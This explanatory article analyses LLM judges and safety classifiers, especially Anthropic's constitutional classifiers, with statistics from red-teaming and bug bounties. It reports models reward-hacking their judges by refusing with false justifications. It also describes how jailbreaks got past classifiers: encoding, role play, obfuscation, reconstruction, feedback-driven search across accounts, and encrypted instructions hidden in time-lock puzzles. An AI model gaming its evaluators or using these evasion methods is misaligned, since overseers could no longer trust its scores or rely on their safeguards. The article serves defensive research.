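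Removing the question from the judge's input worked much better. On arithmetic, it reduced the rate at which the larger judge accepted empty answers from 88% to zero. The change narrowed what the judge read, and therefore its task, but not the verdicts it could give. On general reasoning questions, the larger judge still accepted half of the empty answers. Some answers also can't be compared fairly without the question. The test covered only empty answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge also began to reject more correct ones.

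### Judges as targets during training

The failed training run shows why training is a severe test. Training generates a huge number of answers, scores each one, and reinforces those that score well, so it works as an adaptive attack even though nobody intends one.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of language model judges. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of good judgment and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train other models, and checked those models with gpt-oss-120b.

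The judges did not pass on just their single most likely score. The researchers calculated

reward = sum of (each score × its probability),

so a judge that gave 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 produced a reward of 7.4. This makes training more efficient, but it also reveals small improvements that a whole-number score would hide. If those improvements come from misleading the judge, the training reinforces them too.

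Models trained with judges that gave only a score earned ever higher rewards, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model used as a check, eventually fell. Models trained with judges that reasoned first came to receive very high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned to refuse the request and give a false justification for refusing, which both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored highly.

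The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the Llama model above much stronger models such as o4-mini. Training with judges that compared two answers, instead of scoring one, produced another Llama model that outranked several leading models. Having judges reason or compare answers did not prevent the problem, and neither did the rule and formatting safeguards that Liu and colleagues had added to the judge's prompt to discourage such answers.

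### Does training the judge solve the problem?

Many of these judges were general chatbots following a prompt, and a model trained for the task might do better. Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence that it can. They trained Master-RM on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences that contained no solution and were marked "no". It almost never accepted an empty answer, even of a type absent from its training data. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

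Training models to grade in general was less dependable. General-Verifier, a model trained for grading, accepted one of the empty answers 87% of the time on competition mathematics. In Li and colleagues' tests of scoring, attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time on average against models trained as judges and 75.6% against general-purpose models. Attacks on JudgeLM-13B, the most resistant of the trained judges, succeeded 62.3% of the time on average, but the rate for individual attacks ranged from 27% to 96%.

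Master-RM's results also come from a fixed list of empty answers. Zhao and colleagues showed that an automatic search could find new ones that fooled GPT-4o, but did not run that search against Master-RM. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had special training too. Reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed set of examples, so this test did little to predict how differently they would behave once another model was training against them.

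## Constitutional classifiers as a yes-or-no check on an open-ended model

Like Master-RM, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are judges trained for a single task. They score whether a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude contains help with weapons of mass destruction, and software blocks the reply if the score is too high. The system uses a narrow judgment to guard a model that can still write any text.

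Constitutional classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on these because an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

### From written rules to a blocked reply

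The researchers start by writing a "constitution" that lists forbidden topics, such as buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry and common medicines. Adding training examples based on the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to tell attacks from ordinary chemistry.

A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse then writes questions and answers on all these topics. Software creates more examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the lists and generate new data.

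These examples train two classifiers. The input classifier is a language model that reads the user's prompt inside a fixed template and predicts the next word, which labels the prompt harmful or not harmful. It also learns to flag prompts that try to set up a code with Claude, since a coded reply might get past the second classifier.

The output classifier reads only Claude's reply. After every token it estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the software cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. The software can't take back text that the user has already read, so one high estimate settles the matter. Training reflects this by gradually replacing the current estimate with the highest one so far:

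P(harmful after t tokens) = highest value of σ(z_s) for any token s up to t,

where z_s is the raw score at token s, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a raw score into a probability. If the estimates for four tokens are 2%, 5%, 60% and 10%, the value after the fourth is still 60%. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the software stopped the reply too late in 117.

Finally, the researchers try many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and keep the pair that catches the most attacks within set limits on false positives. One limit is that the share of conversations blocked in a public collection of longer chats may rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

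### The prototype and the later version

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. About 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours in total. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

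Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none contained answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing an answer so long that it matched many items on the marking scheme.

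In one report, the model did seem to answer everything, but only because the software failed to stop the reply when the output classifier correctly flagged it, and sent up to 128 more tokens.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was not usable. Sharma and colleagues then trained a later version on a different constitution, limited to chemical weapons, with a much longer list of permitted topics. On synthetic attacks, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points), an increase that was not statistically significant. Compute use rose by 23.7%.

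The two results can't be combined into one, because people attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, while the later version had faced only automated attacks. The rise in refusals was small overall but larger for chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless user questions about chemistry, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

### The public challenge of February 2025

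Anthropic's 2025 blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a week in which anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying.

The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, and another came close to one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful methods included encoding the text, role play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection.

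The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally update them after spotting an attack. But a real attacker can work for longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

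### Why reading the answer alone failed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals the names of harmless things.

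An output classifier can't reliably catch the second kind, because the key to the disguise may be in the prompt, which the classifier doesn't read. The same reply could be a recipe in one conversation and instructions for a weapon in another, and no threshold could separate the two because their text is identical.

The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads Claude's answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt, then rechecks the conversation in batches as Claude writes. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this without new training.

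The judges that accepted empty answers did better with less to read, but in this case the prompt contains evidence that the reply lacks. The prompt also contains text that the attacker wrote, so an exchange classifier is exposed to manipulation that never reaches an output classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues found serious vulnerabilities about half as often in the exchange classifier as in the older pair. Reading the prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the exchange classifier is also a larger model than the old output classifier. The larger model made the new system use 50% more compute.

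### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. It checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. A false alarm at this stage uses some compute but doesn't bother the user, so the threshold for passing on an exchange can be low. If the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and passes on 10% of traffic, the two together use on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. With newer models and better engineering as well, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4.

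Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar two-stage system, but its first stage checks only whether the conversation is on a sensitive topic, such as biology.

A cascade like this blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to fool just one of them. Under a voting rule that lets any one of several judges block a message, the attacker would have to fool all of them. The first stage's low threshold for flagging makes the cascade's risk tolerable.

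The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's internal state instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b),

where ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

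A single odd token can produce a high score, so training averages the raw scores of 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose 15 of them score −4 and one scores +6. That one token's score corresponds to a 99.8% chance of harm, but the average is about −3.4, which corresponds to 3%. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

Harmful replies that begin harmlessly also complicate training. The label covers the whole exchange, so a standard method would penalise the probe for giving a harmless introduction a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to e raised to its averaged score. Tokens that look harmless to the probe then add almost nothing to the training loss, and a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation adds a lot.

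When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

An attacker who can fool only the classifier has to lower its score by 2.2 points to lower the final score by one. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of the two classifiers, and low correlation also makes a vote among judges worthwhile.

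An attacker who keeps the probe's score low avoids the classifier entirely. To guard against this, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, or 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally blocks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, but the red-teaming didn't test it separately.

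### Did the newer systems get harder to break?

Anthropic paid outsiders to try to make each system answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
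|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rates fall steadily, but the counts behind them are small. At the oldest system's rate, one would expect 4.2 finds in 226,000 queries and 3.7 in 198,000. If λ is the expected number and the queries are independent, the chance of k finds or fewer is

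e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^k/k!).

This gives a probability of about 0.21 for the exchange classifier's two finds and 0.12 for the final system's one. Results this good would therefore be fairly common even if neither system were better than the oldest. The cascade's five finds, against an expected 10.6, have a probability of about 0.05.

These calculations treat the oldest system's rate as exact, although it is estimated from only 13 finds. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the probabilities to about 0.25 for the exchange classifier, 0.11 for the cascade and 0.15 for the final system.

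Since the three newer systems all read the whole exchange, they can be pooled for a clearer result. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, compared with 18.6 expected at the old rate. A gap that large would arise by chance 4% to 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer systems as a group are harder to break, but it doesn't show how they rank against each other.

The queries are not really independent either, because one skilled person may send thousands of related prompts and find several weaknesses. Anthropic also changed the conditions before testing the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the rewards for universal attacks and lowering them for partial ones. The lower rewards may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that would have counted as high-risk.

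The attacks found also differed in severity. Four attacks on the oldest system got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. None did against the cascade or the final system, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) calls these classifiers the state of the art, but describes their safety claims as "fundamentally heuristic" because no proof supports them.

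The drop in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a fall of 87%. But the newer paper measured the older design's rate at 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The saving in computing power is much clearer. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing power used.

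### How much a successful jailbreak is worth

Sharma and colleagues estimate how much less detailed answers would hold an attacker back, using a simple model of a scientific process in which every step has to work. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with fully detailed answers and 50% with half the detail. From their best red-teamer's results, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

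0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, that gives about a 1 in 470,000 chance of finishing, compared with 1 in 13 for someone with an unguarded model, so the classifiers appear to reduce the danger about 36,000-fold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a failed step ends the project, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If the attacker can retry each failed step once with the same odds, the chance of finishing the project is about 7% with the classifiers and 88% without them, a reduction of only about 13-fold.

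Jailbreaking may also make a model less accurate, and the share of normal accuracy it loses is called the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA, where guessing gets about 25% of answers right, to test two attacks that disguise text. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, so the jailbreak taxes were 56% and 34%.

Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%, partly because stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. The strongest attack in the study got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers nearly every time, with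 almost no loss of capability.

These averages can't be compared directly with the two GPQA results, because the attacks and most of the questions differed. Zhu and colleagues also used harmless multiple-choice questions, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers. For each jailbreak, they reported the best of ten ways of asking, which would be harder for a real attacker to identify without knowing the answers. The loss was larger on questions that need more reasoning, and a preliminary test on a longer task the model did by itself showed a loss of 40%. Even so, they advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

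### Classifiers on the Fable models

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms. Approved organisations get Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Everyone else gets Fable 5, whose classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

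A false positive therefore gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which lets Anthropic set the threshold lower. At launch, the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions.

The classifiers also covered far more than the earlier ones. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, so Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that people with harmful aims can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. That disguise doesn't help against a classifier that also blocks ordinary research, but blocking so much made Fable nearly useless to biologists. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The classifier still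 blocks virology and toxicology, along with a margin of requests that are probably harmless.

The evidence on how well these safeguards resist attack is mixed. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own hacking tests, as it should if the classifiers catch nearly all such work. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours on a bounty for the cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. SC Media reports that other partners found a handful of jailbreaks. One of them used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, after five days of repeated attempts.

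According to ThreatCluster's timeline, the US government suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, days after its launch, following the discovery of a jailbreak. Access returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic has since drafted a framework for rating jailbreaks by severity, which would help separate how often a safeguard fails from how much damage a failure does. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the safety margin on cybersecurity and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

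*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested these models from outside Anthropic. Two kinds of automated jailbreak, each tried on 7,826 harmful requests, succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. Most of the requests concerned subjects the classifiers don't cover, such as hate speech and fraud, so these rates mainly reflect the models' own refusals. A different model generated the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may partly explain its higher rate.

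On exploit development and ransomware, which the classifiers cover, the attacks almost never worked on either Fable model but sometimes worked on Opus 4.8. The same was true of election interference, which the classifiers don't cover, so something other than the classifiers may explain the difference.

### What narrowness contributes

Some of the protection comes simply from having a second barrier. The classifiers are separate from Claude, so an attack that overcomes the model's refusals does not disable them, as SecurityWeek reports. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on a tenth of the prompts from the prototype test. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against ordinary Claude. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. (The first figure is low because participants had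 changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers.)

The prototype's strict threshold explains only part of this drop. A filter that blocked 44% of messages at random would have lowered the success rate from 14% to about 8%. An improved version also let through fewer of these attacks than the prototype while refusing only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, though the participants could not adapt their attacks to it.

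The classifiers' results depended on special training as well as a narrow question. Sharma and colleagues compared the later version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier. The prompted classifiers had the same forbidden subject and the same two possible verdicts, and they also added a second barrier. The trained classifiers used a smaller model, but they stopped more attacks and refused less real traffic. They also cost less.

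The narrow output made other defences possible. Besides setting a threshold on the score, a developer can use it to decide which exchanges need a second check, or average it with another score.

The effect of a narrow subject is harder to judge. A narrow subject keeps false positives rare in general traffic, because most conversations have nothing to do with chemical weapons, so a developer can set a stricter threshold than would be practical for a general filter. The classifiers also worked better when the researchers built them from a version of Claude without safety training, probably because that training teaches a broader idea of harm that conflicts with the specific rules. But Anthropic chose a much broader subject for Fable 5's biology classifier because it doubted that a narrow one would stop skilled attackers, and even a classifier that covers only bomb-making can fail.

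No test in these studies varies only the range of content a classifier covers. Such a test would compare two classifiers, one for chemical weapons and one for all harmful content, built from the same model with the same amount of training data. Both would block the same share of harmless traffic, and attackers would spend equal effort trying to get the same chemical-weapons answers past each.

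## Why narrow checks fail

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from helping anyone make a bomb while leaving their other abilities intact. They chose this very narrow subject as an easier version of the general jailbreak problem, but every defence they tested failed against at least one kind of attack. Their results and later research point to three causes: the boundary of a narrow subject can be unclear, attackers adapt to the check, and the check may be weaker than the model or have access to only part of what the attacker is doing.

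### A narrow subject with an unclear boundary

The researchers first had to define what counted as help. An answer counted only if it gave accurate technical detail that went well beyond an encyclopedia's basic description and was not already in the user's message. The exchange as a whole also had to be enough for a middle-school student to build a device that could easily kill someone. Firearms, nuclear weapons and devices that kill by fire or poison did not count. The yes-or-no question is harder than it looks because answering it requires judging accuracy, completeness and the reader's skill.

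The researchers graded the answers by hand because a developer could have used an automated grader as a filter, blocked every answer it marked as harmful, and achieved a perfect score. At least two researchers had to agree on borderline cases. They could not read every answer, so software selected suspicious ones for them, and some of the reported success rates are therefore minimums.

The study covered seven safety-trained models from OpenAI and Anthropic, three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with extra training on attacks, and five existing classifiers. Wang and colleagues also built a classifier in which GPT-4o reads the whole conversation, works through a checklist and gives a verdict. Software blocks the answer if GPT-4o answers "yes" to any item on the checklist or departs from the expected format.

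The 321 published jailbreaks failed against all the safety-trained models except the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none worked on the versions with extra training. But a hand-written request about one simple kind of device worked on every model. It succeeded in 20% to 100% of attempts on the safety-trained models and 10% to 60% on the versions with extra training, although there were only about ten attempts per model. The models had probably learned to refuse requests that resembled familiar ones, so they missed unfamiliar requests that the definition also covered.

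The researchers lowered each classifier's threshold until the classifier blocked every successful attack. They considered it broken if it then also blocked more than 5% of harmless requests.

| Classifier | Published jailbreaks | Requests rewritten by a model | Simple device | Planted instructions | Automated string search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short prompt | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
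| Llama Guard 2, full prompt | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, Mistral | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | not tested |
| Checklist classifier, GPT-4o | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 100% in the last row comes from a single failure among the 321 published jailbreaks. The checklist classifier reasons and then returns only a verdict, so the developer has no threshold to lower and could have stopped this last attack only by refusing everything. The 100% therefore exaggerates how often the classifier fails, which was 0.3% of the time on this set. But an attacker needs only one method that works. This one worked consistently, so running the classifier several times and taking a vote would not have helped much.

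A threshold does not always solve the problem either. The HarmBench classifier based on GPT-4o had one, but some harmful answers with planted instructions scored so low that catching them would have meant refusing every harmless request.

That classifier had the strongest underlying model of the five existing ones, and it resisted the other three attacks it faced. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater capability creates new vulnerabilities, which is plausible because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. But their checklist classifier also used GPT-4o and resisted the same type of attack. It put random tags around the conversation, changed the text to capitals and rejected any reply in the wrong format. Capability may have created the weakness, but how the software presented the text seems to have mattered at least as much.

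When a boundary is unclear, developers can forbid more than the harm itself, though this causes more false positives. The checklist classifier flagged bomb-related content even when the content did not meet the full definition, and Anthropic later did something similar on a much larger scale when it blocked almost all biology on Fable 5. Developers can also train the classifier on examples from both sides of the boundary. Wang and colleagues suggest that this would fix their classifier's one failure, but their evidence is weak because the GPT-4o classifier from HarmBench caught all the published jailbreaks without special training. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are better evidence that training on permitted and forbidden topics helps.

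### Attackers adapt to the check

The 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with adaptive attacks used four approaches.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Train the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
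| Add a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run a secret test | Data Sentinel | every attempt |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In the original tests, MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost none.

The detectors are the narrowest of these defences because each only has to decide whether a text is safe. Attacks in the study succeeded least often against PIGuard, but the other three detectors did about as badly as the defences that changed the prompt or trained the model. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the figures can't be used to rank the four approaches.

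Data Sentinel shows how a narrow check can work correctly and still miss an attack. It has a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the key correctly. A correct repetition shows only that the text did not disrupt that exercise, so the text may still be harmful. Nasr and colleagues found text that passed this test and still made the main model detect spam when its assigned task was to judge sentiment, or the reverse. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

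More recent tests confirm that fixed attacks make defenses look stronger than they are. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes attempts to get two small open models to produce 300 kinds of harmful content. For each kind, it compares one fixed prompt with up to ten attempts by another language model, which could revise its request after each failure. The self-reminder in the table adds a note about safety after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data.

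| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, spotlighting did as well as the self-reminder against the fixed prompts, but spotlighting was about twice as easy to beat in ten attempts.

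The layered defence combines both changes to the prompt with a narrow judgment. After writing a reply, the model rereads it in a fresh context and gives a one-word verdict on whether it is harmful. On Qwen, the changes to the prompt alone would have let through 18.3% of the fixed attacks, and the check reduced this to 9.7%. The full defence also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests designed to look harmful, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The check provided much of the benefit but caused only 16 of the 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

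A narrow check can also make a defence worse. In an earlier version, Bayoumi and colleagues used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, which then reached the model with no defence and produced 73% of the successful attacks.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) tested agents that browse and click through websites for a user. The attacks used ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led somewhere harmful. After up to ten rounds of adaptation, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, across 10 defences for one type of agent and 11 for another. But most of these defences had barely worked against the original pop-ups, so adaptation does not explain most of the 92%. Adaptation helped most against SnapGuard, a defence that examines screenshots, where the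 success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the other.

Developers usually respond to new attacks by retraining the check on them. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their pop-ups, which reduced the success rate of the original attacks from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged many more harmless pop-ups, apparently because it treated pop-ups in general as suspicious. False alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one type of agent and 76.7% on the other. The researchers do not report testing the retrained detector against a new round of adaptive attacks, so such attacks may still succeed.

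Nasr and colleagues argue that training must keep generating new attacks against the current version of the model, as Howe and colleagues' adversarial training did.

### What a blocked request tells the attacker

A service that blocks some requests and answers others tells attackers which attempts worked, even if it hides the classifier's confidence scores.

In a short attack, the number of attempts may matter more than learning from each one. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated part of their test without showing the attacking model any replies, telling it only that each earlier attempt had failed. Across 100 kinds of harmful content, it beat the layered defence on Qwen 41 times, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 with the fixed prompts. Vaguer refusals would therefore have done little to stop it.

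Extra attempts do not help equally with every request. If each attempt against the layered defence on Qwen had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.097)^10 = 0.64.

The measured rate was 45%, probably because the model resisted some requests much more strongly than others.

Feedback is more useful to an attacker who can try many variations and reuse the ones that work. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who needs several separate answers to complete a harmful task and can vary how requests look and which accounts send them. The attacker's median success rate was 47.2% with one fixed approach and 99.4% with a standard learning method whose only feedback was whether each request got through.

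If r is the chance that the best approach gets a given piece past the check, and the attacker can make R independent attempts at each piece, then

chance of getting every piece = product over all pieces of [1 − (1 − r)^R].

Suppose a task needs four pieces and the check blocks half of the requests for each. With one attempt per piece, the attacker has a 6% chance of getting all four. With five attempts per piece, the chance is 88%. If feedback helps the attacker find an approach that gets through 90% of the time, two attempts per piece give a 96% chance.

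An attacker with enough attempts can use feedback to defeat even strong classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, using only feedback on whether each request was flagged. The attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries and set off many flags. Repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned, but OpenAI had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. The researchers recommend monitoring many interactions together as well as checking each one.

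Rate limits and bans can make such a search much harder. Suppose an attack needs 500,000 queries, the classifier flags half of them, and the service bans an account after ten flags. Each account then lasts about 20 queries, so the attacker needs about 25,000 accounts. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's probe-based system, an average user would collect ten flags only after about 20,000 messages, so the rule would ban few ordinary users. A chemist or biologist might reach the limit much sooner.

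The same rule would hardly affect the attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' test, who needed no more than ten attempts per target. It would also do little against someone who develops an attack on a model with no bans and then reuses it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pop-ups adapted to one agent succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average against two other agents with the same defences. Attacks do not always transfer this well, though, and in Bayoumi and colleagues' test only 7% of the prompts that beat a defended Qwen also worked when tried once on Llama with the same defence.

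### A checker weaker than the model it checks

Developers want checks to be cheap, so they often use a smaller model than the one they are protecting. An attacker may then be able to write something that the larger model can interpret but the checker cannot.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some cases, no filter that accepts or rejects prompts can work if it runs much faster than the model it protects. Its main theorem states that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones.

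The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long series of steps. One well-known design asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. The number n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. For example, let n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Without the primes, the calculation takes ten squarings. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4, because powers of 2 repeat in a cycle whose length divides (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The answer is then simply 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use numbers far too large to factor.

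In the proof, the attacker writes a harmless-looking prompt that hides an encrypted instruction and a puzzle whose solution reveals the key. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. The paper also proves results for other kinds of filter.

| What the filter reads | Cryptographic assumption | Extra condition | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | None | Those much faster than the model |
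| Prompts | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | The model and attacker share a secret key | All efficient filters |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | The model has a public key that the attacker uses | All efficient filters |
| Prompts and answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | Nobody can easily tell which answers are harmful | All efficient filters, even some slower than the model |

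In each case the filter has only two possible outputs, and the proofs don't depend on how many subjects are forbidden, so narrowing either one would not avoid the problem.

The theorems prove that some models defeat every such filter, not that filters for today's models are useless. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways. An ordinary chatbot does not search harmless-looking prompts for encrypted instructions and carry them out. The theorem about answers also assumes that harm is hard to recognise. If a filter can easily tell whether an answer contains instructions for a weapon, the theorem does not apply to that judgment.

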